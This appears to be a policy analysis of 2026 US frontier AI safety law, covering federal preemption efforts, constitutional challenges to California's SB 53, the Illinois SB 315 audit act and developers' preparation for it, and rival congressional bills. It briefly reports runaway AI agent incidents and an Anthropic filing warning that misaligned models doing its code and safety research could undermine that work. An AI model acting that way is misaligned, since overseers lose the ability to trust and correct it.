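Jung expects the Justice Department to have more trouble with cases it brings alone than with cases like Colorado's, where a company sued first. A company that must spend money to comply has an obvious injury to show a court, while the federal government has to establish an interest of its own.

In August 2026, the department supported another xAI suit by filing a statement of interest in the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that creates fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This was a smaller commitment than in Colorado, because a statement of interest gives the court the government's views without making the government a party. The Minnesota law does not concern testing for catastrophic risk either.

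Jung's June review of the federal campaign mentions no lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Illinois had not yet enacted its law. Someone could have sued later in the year, but the most likely plaintiffs had taken positions that would make a suit awkward. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI wanted Congress to write all three state laws into federal law.

Of the large developers, xAI is the most plausible challenger, because it has been willing to sue states and because Lawfare expected SB 53 to require more change from it than from its rivals. At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over a different disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the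 case continued.

The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows redactions for trade secrets. The speech argument is more relevant to SB 53, since both laws make a company publish information it might prefer to keep private.

### Constitutional arguments that could reach disclosure and audits

The order gave the task force three grounds for challenging a state AI law: that it interferes with trade between states in a way the Constitution forbids, that federal regulations already displace it, or that the attorney general considers it illegal for some other reason. The last ground, which Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) quotes, lets the Justice Department raise almost any argument.

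**Interstate commerce.** The order's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders is close to the argument that pork producers lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so the cost of the ban fell mostly on farmers in other states. The Supreme Court nonetheless rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects outside the state. The justices disagreed about when a court may weigh a law's burden against its local benefits, so challengers can still invoke that balancing test, known as the *Pike* test.

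SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law. Farmers had to rebuild barns to keep selling in California, while a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing one set of documents and can sell the same model everywhere. SB 53 also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, so California can hardly be favoring local companies over outsiders.

An audit costs more than producing a document, so a developer facing several different state audits each year would have a stronger case against the state laws. The case would be stronger still if two states made contradictory demands that no single audit could satisfy. Only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement so far.

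**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment is a more serious threat to the disclosure duties. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about its product, but stricter with laws that make it express an opinion on a disputed subject. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this distinction against the state in two 2024 cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

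A developer could argue that a frontier AI framework is also an opinion, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which capabilities should count as dangerous. The reports in *NetChoice* went to the state on request and were not public, so confidentiality alone would not protect the summaries that SB 53 requires from a similar challenge.

California could answer that those two cases concerned opinions about speech itself, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Much of what the law requires companies to disclose is factual, such as which tests they ran and whether outsiders took part. Those requirements seem likely to survive even if a court threw out the more speculative parts. Courts hearing challenges to the New York and Illinois laws would not have to follow the California decisions.

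This First Amendment argument is weaker against an audit duty, because an audit does not require the developer to say anything new in public. Keeping records and allowing inspections are ordinary obligations for regulated companies. If a court struck down only the requirement to publish risk assessments, a developer might still need test records and an auditor, so delaying record keeping because of a First Amendment challenge would make little sense.

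The task force could also argue that federal law already preempts the state duties, but in 2026 it had little to support that argument. Commerce had produced no standard, the FCC had adopted no disclosure rule, and the FTC's proposal targeted laws that change a model's answers.

### What lawyers told companies to do

Law firms mostly advised their clients to keep complying with state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) said that state AI laws "remain enforceable" unless a court or Congress acts. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* recommended following the federal process while preparing for the state laws due to take effect in the coming year. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) advised companies operating in several states to watch for the Commerce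 list.

Most of this advice was for businesses that use AI, such as employers that screen job applicants, not for the few companies that train frontier models. ZwillGen expected the administration to target bias testing, impact assessments and transparency requirements. Of these, only transparency requirements are a large part of the frontier safety laws. General legal warnings to employers about Colorado's law are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google DeepMind responded to New York's.

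The advice is also low-risk for law firms and easy for clients to follow. A firm that told a client to ignore a valid state law would risk a complaint if the client were fined, so firms recommend caution whether or not they expect the law to survive. Monitoring costs a client little, and "prepare to comply" can mean anything from reading the statute to hiring an auditor.

The FTC's proposal made the advice harder for some businesses to follow. Under the commission's theory, a company that adjusted its hiring software to satisfy a state discrimination law could be deceiving its customers. It would risk federal action if it complied and state action if it refused, which is a good reason to delay an expensive change. Frontier developers do not face this conflict over their safety duties, because they can publish a test result without altering the model.

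### Voluntary federal oversight in the fall of 2026

By the summer, the administration had shifted much of its effort from the order to Congress, where it had sent a legislative framework in March. In the fall it turned to voluntary cooperation with frontier developers and to a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. In November, the Justice Department set up another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. The task force created in January had the sole job of challenging state laws.

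Voluntary federal oversight does not displace state law, because it creates no federal duty that a state duty could conflict with. A developer that lets federal experts test its model still has to publish a framework in California, and it probably has to mention those experts when it reports on outside evaluators.

In late September, Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws, arguing that existing law was enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). His position complicated the campaign against state AI laws, since a new federal statute was the most reliable way to preempt them. Five days earlier, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had asked Congress for comprehensive regulation of AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

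The fall changes probably eased the pressure on states a little, mainly because they gave the administration other things to do. The administration did not withdraw the order, and the Justice Department can still join the suit if a company challenges a frontier safety law in court. EPIC had contested each federal move since December 2025 and was still doing so in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On December 2, 30 days before New York's duties were due to begin, EPIC's head, Alan Butler, debated preemption with a Utah legislator and a technology industry representative (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

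## May to December 2026: the Illinois audit law and developers' preparation for it

The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The act revives the yearly compliance audit that California legislators had cut from SB 53. Developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028, and Congress or a court could remove the requirement before then. If doubt about preemption affects when developers prepare, the effect should be easiest to see with this audit, because any work they do for it before 2028 is early.

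### What the auditor checks

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire one. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029 and need an auditor by April 1.

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which sets rules for frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the act's obligations generally, but the act's text is narrower. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly. But the framework must describe how the company responds to safety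 incidents, and the auditor would check whether the company did what it described.

The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, not whether those tests were any good. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or the developer to run any new tests. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) overstates what the law demands when it says the audits examine "model risks and mitigations". Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a model could still be risky to release even if the company carried out every step in its framework and the auditor confirmed it.

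Besides comparing the company's conduct with its promises, the auditor must assess its internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of carrying out the framework and given them the authority to do so. Companies benefit most from preparing early for this part of the audit, because they can gather old test results shortly beforehand but can't show that an executive had the power to delay a release last year if nobody did.

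The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

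The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets and security. DLA Piper points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. But the act exempts full reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The act does not require the auditor to alert the state if it finds something dangerous.

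The independence rules could make auditors harder to find. The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not define "financial interest." An organization already paid to test a developer's models would have the technical experience the act requires of an auditor, but someone could argue that it depends financially on the developer. A cautious developer would look for a different auditor, and there may be few others.

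### Who supported the bill

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. All five opponents were Republicans. Digital Policy Alert records that the Senate voted on May 21 and the legislature finished work on the bill on May 29.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In April, they had disagreed over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. OpenAI supported it. Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which would have required a published plan for public safety and child protection and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death (Fortune, 2026).

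OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". After the bill passed, the company called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. In June it had urged Congress not to block state AI rules before passing a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

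The endorsements make it more likely that the two companies will be ready in 2028, because a developer that praised the audit in public would be embarrassed to miss it. They were also easy to give, because the audit was more than a year and a half away and would measure each company against promises it wrote itself. Lansing notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 in California but endorsed the far weaker SB 53. SB 1047 would have required a broader audit than Illinois does.

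A stricter proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic in Illinois may therefore have depended on the Illinois audit being modest.

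Several trade groups opposed SB 315, including TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

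The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this argument weak, since the 2028 start leaves time to develop auditing methods and the law will create demand for them. It also points out that checking a company against its own framework avoids the dispute over what counts as a safe model. This answers most of Linero's objection well, though auditors will still need a lot of judgment to decide whether a company has "substantially complied" and to review its internal controls. Vague promises are a bigger problem. The center quotes one framework that says "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the company had broken that promise.

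The law is less certain to create demand for auditors while it might be preempted. An auditing firm deciding whether to hire model safety experts faces the same doubt as the developers, and it has only a few possible clients. If developers wait to sign contracts until they know whether the audit requirement will survive, firms have little reason to expand, and there could be a shortage when all the developers need an auditor at once. A developer could then be without an auditor in 2028 even if its own records were in order.

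Under the act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has much practice yet at auditing frontier AI frameworks. The first few audits will probably shape what later auditors consider normal, so early clients would have some influence over how audits work. A developer that wants a narrow, document-based review therefore has a reason to commission one before a rival commissions something more demanding.

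### When preparation has to begin

How late a developer can start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes and on an ambiguity in the act. The act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor beginning on January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. Under a strict reading, the developer needs an auditor in place on that day, but under a looser reading it could hire one at any time in 2028.

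| Time needed to prepare | Latest start under the strict reading | Latest start under the loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 |
| 12 months | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| 18 months | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 |

A careful developer would plan around the strict reading unless Illinois officials said otherwise. Even under that reading, only a company that needed 18 months to prepare would be late in early December 2026. It would have had to start five days before Pritzker signed the bill, though more than a month after the legislature passed it. A company that needed a year would still have almost four weeks before it had to start.

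Eighteen months seems too long for developers that already publish frameworks and system cards. They have to choose an auditor, agree on security rules, organize their documents and fix any problems a first internal check finds. A year should be enough, and a well-organized company might need only six months. A company with a vague framework and no clear line of responsibility would need longer.

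A developer should keep records in an auditable form by the start of 2027, even if it doesn't hire an auditor until much later. The transparency report requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the audits start, and the act does not specify what period the first audit covers. An auditor in 2028 could reasonably ask whether the company's 2027 transparency reports matched the tests it had run.

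Under the decision rule for building early, a developer loses nothing by waiting if the uncertainty will be resolved before the latest date it can start. A developer that needs six months can wait through the first half of 2027 to see what Congress does before committing to an auditor. Even if it were certain that the law would survive, it would have little reason to sign a contract in 2026, so the absence of contracts by December 2026 is almost no evidence that doubt about preemption has delayed anyone.

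The act also makes some early preparation less likely to be wasted. Unlike California's clause on federal substitutes, the Illinois clause can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule includes comparable audits. A developer that followed the federal rule instead would still face an audit and could use most of the same preparation. The work would lose much of its value only if Congress or a court removed the state duty and no other audit requirement replaced it, and some bills in Congress propose federal audits.

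### Why the fines give little reason to prepare

A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has broken the law before. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours and $3 million in a little over two days. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours.

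Suppose a developer skipped the audit every year from 2028 through 2032, the state sued each time, and the court counted one violation a year and imposed the maximum fine. The fines would total $13 million. If an audit cost more than $3 million a year, including staff time, paying the fines would be cheaper than complying.

The decision rule leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparation useful only for Illinois costs $3 million and that rushing it adds $1 million. If being unready would bring only a $1 million fine, the developer should build early when the law has more than a 60% chance of surviving. If being unready would cost $10 million in lost business and damaged standing, the threshold falls to about 21%.

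Most of the pressure to prepare therefore has to come from something other than the fine. A missing audit would be easy to notice because the developer has to publish the results. It would also invite questions from the attorney general about the rest of the company's compliance. California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can use older laws when a safety statute does not fit, and the Illinois act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

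Developers can't realistically avoid the audit by leaving Illinois either. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the U.S. AI market. Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

### What developers have done so far

OpenAI took the clearest public step when it released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Crowell & Moring describes the document as expressly designed to match the requirements of all three states. California had required a framework since January 2026, while Illinois doesn't require one until 2028, about 19 months after the release. The two states' lists of required topics are nearly the same, so OpenAI could prepare for Illinois with the same document it used to comply with California's law.

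A developer can also publish a framework without preparing for an audit of it. As the Midas Project complained in September, OpenAI's system cards lacked the risk tiers that its new framework calls for. A trial audit that summer should have revealed the mismatch, most likely before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. This is some evidence that OpenAI had not yet run a trial audit, or at least had not acted on one.

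Law firms recommended early steps. Levi and colleagues suggested that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. Crowell & Moring advised developers to start identifying qualified evaluators and working out what a credible audit would involve. Neither firm reported that a developer had taken these steps. DLA Piper's note and Dougherty's report on the signing also didn't mention an auditor contract, an audit hire or an agreement on access. Those accounts appeared too soon after the signing to capture much preparation, and developers rarely announce such contracts.

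Anthropic's preparations for SB 53 suggest that a developer might not make its compliance plan public until shortly before a law takes effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The law took effect 13 days later. Anthropic had been publishing much of the underlying material for years, so it was prepared well before the announcement. If it kept the same schedule for the Illinois audit, it would not announce its plan until December 2027.

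Anthropic's securities filing, made public in October 2026 before the company sold shares, might also show preparation, since companies use these filings to warn investors about risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of warnings in a filing of roughly 300. According to the filing, Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Misaligned behavior by those models could undermine that work, and the company may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

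These warnings are relevant to an audit because the Illinois framework must cover risks from internal use. If Claude runs a safety test and writes up the result, an auditor needs a way to confirm that the record is accurate, and the company needs someone with the authority to approve it. The warnings are not evidence that Anthropic has hired an auditor or designed such a process for Illinois.

The visible preparation is thus a framework that California already required. Developers may be waiting, either because the law might not survive or because 2028 is still far away. Or they may have started but have no reason to tell anyone. Both are probably true of different parts of the work. The companies that endorsed the bill have likely compared its text with their existing records, which a few lawyers and safety staff could do in weeks. They have less reason to commit to an auditor before they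 know what Congress will do.

The evidence should become more useful in the second half of 2027. By then, even a developer that needs only six months to prepare will have passed its latest start date under the strict reading. If a developer still had no auditor and the law was still under threat, doubt about preemption would be a more plausible explanation than it being too early to start.

### Other reasons to be ready for an auditor

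If developers announce audits in 2027, the Illinois law may not be the reason, because European rules already push them toward better records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. According to Crowell & Moring, the European rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so they also reach developers that Illinois doesn't cover. The European rules could easily account for a new risk register or a larger evaluation team, but they are a weaker explanation for an audit built around the requirements of Illinois law.

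Customers may want assurance too. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. An independent audit report might reassure some of them, although a customer worried about a government ban would care more about the outcome in court. DLA Piper says the published Illinois audits may affect companies that build products on the audited models. Those companies might come to expect a clean report from every supplier, even in years when no law required one.

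Insurance is a less convincing reason than it appears, because audits are more likely to help with ordinary coverage, such as for a limited data breach, than with catastrophic losses. An insurer might offer better terms to a developer that can prove it follows its own rules. But Anthropic's filing warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and an audit would not give insurers more money to pay for one.

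Once a developer's shares trade publicly, an audit report that lists material deviations could move the share price and lead shareholders to ask whether the company had misled them. This gives the developer a reason to run a private trial audit first, so that it can fix problems before an auditor has to include them in a published report. The reason depends on the Illinois law, because without it the developer wouldn't have to publish the results.

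If a developer voluntarily makes a firm promise of outside review in its framework, SB 53 already requires it to keep that promise, whatever happens in Illinois. Some developers also let federal experts test their models, and could reuse parts of those access arrangements for an auditor.

Comparing companies would not separate these influences, since the largest developers operate in Illinois and Europe and share many customers. Examining the details of what each company builds would be more useful.

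| Possible step | Explanation without Illinois | Detail that would point to Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Trial audit | Questions from customers or insurers | The auditor goes through Section 10 of the act and judges "substantial" compliance |
| Auditor contract | A promise in the company's own framework | The contract starts around January 2028 and copies the act's ban on financial interests |
| New compliance staff | European rules or a stock market listing | The job description includes managing the Illinois audit |
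| Secure access for outsiders | Federal or private model testing | Outsiders can read unredacted reports but do not use the model |

If a developer signed an auditor in 2027 but kept the right to cancel should Congress or a court remove the Illinois duty, the contract would also be direct evidence that the developer was unsure whether the duty would last. If the contract had no such clause and also covered years in which no law required an audit, the developer probably wanted the audit for other reasons. If a developer suspended its search for an auditor when a preemption bill advanced and resumed it when the bill failed, that would be the strongest evidence that doubt about the law caused delay.

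## March to December 2026: bills in Congress that would replace or preserve state duties

While federal agencies missed the deadlines in the December 2025 order, the argument over state AI laws moved back to Congress, which could remove those laws by statute. In March, the White House wanted Congress to override state laws but proposed little to replace them. In July, the leading House bill would have replaced the Illinois audit with a federal one in nearly the same wording. By December, the main bills would leave stronger state laws in force. None of these proposals is law as of early December 2026.

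### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's draft

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* lists seven aims, including child safety, energy costs and the preemption of state law. The White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). It also urged Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported.

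The framework changed no law, and the word "undue" was open to dispute. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish what they already do, so its supporters could argue that the burden is light. But the framework proposed no federal audit, so a developer that expected Congress to follow the framework had good reason to doubt that it would ever face one.

Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft broadly shared the framework's priorities but differed on copyright and developer liability. It would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

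*White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advised companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal rules. Bloomberg Government thought a lack of consensus could doom the effort. Another bipartisan bill that spring, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have required companies to disclose more about how they build the largest models. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reported that companies wanted one federal disclosure rule instead of several state ones.

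### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They released a discussion draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act, on June 4.

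For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. States would apparently have kept most of their power over how businesses and individuals use AI. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the state duties could have returned at the end of 2029.

In the meantime, developers would have had federal duties much like the state ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes requirements for large developers to publish a framework and for all frontier developers to produce transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have had to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This organization would have verified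 compliance with the law and also assessed adequacy, which Illinois auditors do not have to do.

The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee this system. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that it would turn the states' floor "into a federal ceiling". The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence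 Act of 2026*).

### The audits in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier safety part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Two other Republicans and two Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same computing threshold as the states but classifies developers differently. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Illinois considers only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

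A startup that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would face a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $900 million on AI in three years would not face the federal audit, and because the bill would displace the Illinois audit that would otherwise apply, it would face no audit.

For most companies covered by both, the yearly federal compliance audit would closely match the Illinois audit in its questions, publication deadline and independence rules. Its scope would be slightly narrower, because the federal auditor would check only the framework, while an Illinois auditor also checks duties such as transparency reports.

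The penalties are much heavier because each day would count as a separate violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in Illinois for a first violation, so a developer that went 90 days without a required auditor could owe $90 million. In the earlier example with a $1 million fine, a developer should build early if the duty had more than a 60% chance of surviving. With a $90 million fine, that threshold falls to about 3%.

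Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would assess whether a company's promises and safeguards were good enough, while the compliance auditor would check whether the company kept its promises. The verifier's test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and a developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems.

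There is no established way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe. The bill would let each verifier choose its own method, subject to approval by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could choose the more lenient one. As the main safeguard, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved proved unsafe, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the threat of losing a license, together with competition over speed and price, would lead verifiers to do good work. But price competition could also lead to shallow work, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

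A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to stop developing, releasing or using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. No state frontier law gives officials a comparable power.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

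The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the laws the bill targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children and control over their own AI purchases.

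California could therefore probably continue a suit like its case against OpenAI. Its whistleblower protections would probably also survive, since they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal duties. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop while the federal case continued.

Rep. Trahan's office stressed that the July version preempted less than the June draft, and said the change had won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But the July version preempted more in another respect, because its preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have lasted three years.

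The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean duties enacted after the federal law, which would spare all three existing state laws. Or it could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, which would spare an Illinois audit that matched the federal audit, much as some state duties survived under the statutes that resemble the meat inspection law. The summary from Trahan's office points against the first reading, but courts give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' summary. A developer could not safely stop preparing for Illinois until a court or Congress settled the word's meaning.

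A more serious weakness is that preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up federal incident reporting. Transparency reports would be due immediately, but for up to a year developers might have no legal duty to follow the framework behind them. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

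Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) said the FRONTIER Act improves on a prior proposal but requires critical changes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

### What developers and advocates asked for in the fall

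Pressure for stricter federal rules grew after the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill in mid-September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft under negotiation at the time would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

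On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to set a federal floor. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois would meet only part of this demand, because the auditor would apply rules written by the company.

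OpenAI also supported state laws until Congress acted, but in its June blueprint for copying them into national law, it asked for less than the coalition did.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In June, it opposed blocking state rules before Congress passed a rigorous federal law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, while preserving laws on child safety and some other subjects.

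Anthropic's draft would have required third-party evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed the December order, warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thinks its provisions on security and automated AI research are better.

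After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. This suggests Anthropic wants preemption to reach fewer state laws than its draft did, or at least wants courts to read it narrowly. Anthropic could still want a federal audit to replace the Illinois one, since both of its positions are compatible with replacing state duties once a federal law is in place. The dispute is about how strict that law has to be.

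### The December bills that would preserve stronger state laws

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, although the two were still talking. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. None of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

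All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

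The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

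| Proposal | Audit or evaluation | Who evaluates | Effect on state frontier laws | Start, where known | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | None proposed | Nobody | Removes those that impose "undue burdens" | None | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Audit of compliance and adequacy | Licensed verifier retained by the developer | Ceiling for three years | — | Discussion draft |
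| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy assessments for very large developers | Auditor chosen by the developer, plus a licensed verifier | Ceiling with no end date | Audit: one year after enactment. Verifier: one year after the first suitable license | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations | Independent verification organization | Floor | — | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before release and internal use | Government staff | Floor | Mostly 18 months after enactment | Discussion draft |
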